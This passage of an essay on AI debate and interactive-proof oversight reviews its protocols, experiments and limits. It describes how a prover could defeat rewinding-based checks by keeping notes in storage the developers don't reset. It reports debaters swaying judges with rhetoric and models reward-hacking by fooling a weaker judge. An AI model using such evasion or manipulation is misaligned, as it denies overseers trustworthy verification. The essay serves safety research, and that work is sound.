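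Prover-estimator debate still can't handle some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs, which are long chains in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the parts of an argument that have this structure while people judge the rest. UK AISI also lists as an open problem how to restore counterarguments, which are missing from prover-estimator debate.

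### Managing without an honest opponent

These protocols all need one debater to argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues object that the two debaters may differ in ability, or that neither may have a reason to be honest. They therefore return to a single prover. Earlier work had shown that a single prover can't succeed for every computation that uses an oracle, so they restrict the problem to computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

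Suppose an AI system reaches a verdict on a contract by combining 10,000 human judgements about individual passages, and the verdict would stay the same if up to 5 percent of them were wrong. The system supplies all the judgements, along with a proof that it combined them correctly. If the verdict is wrong, more than 500 of the judgements must be wrong. A person who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 0.6 percent chance of finding none of the wrong ones. The hard part is ensuring that the system can't change its list after learning which ones she will check.

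Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use developers' control over the machine the prover runs on. They save the model's state, ask one question, restore the saved state and ask another. The restored state has no record of the first answer, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit it. In a test based on recognizing handwritten digits, with a small image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 answers from the classifier, while direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million. The verifier became faster than direct calculation on problems where direct calculation needed about seven million answers, and took an eighth as long on the largest problem.

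The guarantee fails if the prover has storage that the developers don't rewind. For example, the purchasing program could write a note about the first question in its shared file and read it when answering the second.

Sometimes the judge shouldn't see the evidence. An employer might want to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without reading his medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no protocol, including debate, can keep the evidence secret for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier has much more time. This is because asking the oracle about something can reveal it, much as a drug company can't ask a laboratory to test a secret molecule without handing over a sample. If the oracle attaches an unforgeable signature to each answer, the prover can prove that it holds genuine answers without showing them.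 Signatures also remove the need for an honest opponent or a robust computation, but people have to trust whoever signs.

### Experiments with human and model judges

The theorems don't show whether real judges and AI systems behave as the protocols require, and experiments have given mixed results. In the earliest tests, short debates didn't help. In later tests, debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but often didn't help when the debaters knew only what the judge knew.

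The newest large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people in five experiments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI consultant argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs and raised accuracy above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but more than two in five judges were still wrong.

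Groups of judges did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent with weighted voting. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop may have been due to chance.

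Debaters can also influence people through rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any one technique. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect, but training a debater to win would similarly favour whatever worked.

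Training seems to benefit from a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without one, and held up over many further steps. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

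In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections, exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each objection to 150 words, which also restricted what an honest critic could explain. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge during training unless developers restrict them in some way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related limit. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games and found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as the system became stronger. These experiments all tested fairly simple debates, without the probability estimates or sensitivity checks that the newer theorems require.

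### Back to the staged video

The plain translation of the new question is whether a judge can reach the right verdict by checking a few small claims instead of the whole answer. This is more than a new name for statement (c), because a judge may be able to check the small claims when the whole answer is beyond her. The frame has also produced theorems, protocols and training methods. The price depends on the protocol:

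| Protocol | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Debaters with unlimited computing power | Mistakes that real debaters can't find |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A fully written argument | Arguments too long to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument whose parts Alice can answer | Correct but fragile arguments, and guarantees for individual questions |
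| Li and colleagues' debate | The same | Correct but fragile arguments |
| One prover, robust computation | A result that survives some wrong answers | Results that depend on every answer |
| One prover with rewinding | The same, and control of the prover's memory | Systems with outside storage |
| One prover with signed answers | A trusted signer | Answers that nobody can vouch for |

In the staged-video example, Alice tells the raters that the diamond is in the vault, and Bob says the camera is pointed at a photograph. Bob points out that the shadows haven't moved since noon, and the judge confirms this by comparing two frames, which is a better outcome than before. But if the AI's evidence consists of patterns in the camera's electronics that match no human concept, Alice and Bob may have no way to split the dispute into claims that a person can judge. This problem is close to Christiano's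 earlier objection to giving raters AI assistants.

It could also end badly if the judge is wrong about the last small claim. For example, the photograph might be so good that everyone who looks at the two frames thinks they show a real diamond. Every protocol in the table assumes that human answers are all correct, or that only a few are wrong. A majority of 100 raters protects against scattered mistakes but not against one that they all make. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving states the assumption as a counterfactual: if people could answer every question in the full computation, the result would have to be safe. He suggests ways to make debate less vulnerable to systematic human error, but expects them to help only partially.

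So interactive proofs reduce the part of statement (c) that concerns the size and complexity of an answer, at least for stable arguments that people can judge piece by piece. We still have to assume that the individual human judgements are reliable, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that when a skilled debater is trying to influence them.

A developer would have to defend further assumptions before relying on debate. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025), training has to come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, the system has to make few mistakes there, its error rate has to stay low after release, and the remaining mistakes must not be able to cause unacceptable harm. An error rate of one in a thousand might be fine for a system that reviews code all day, but not if a single false report about the vault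 is enough to lose the diamond.
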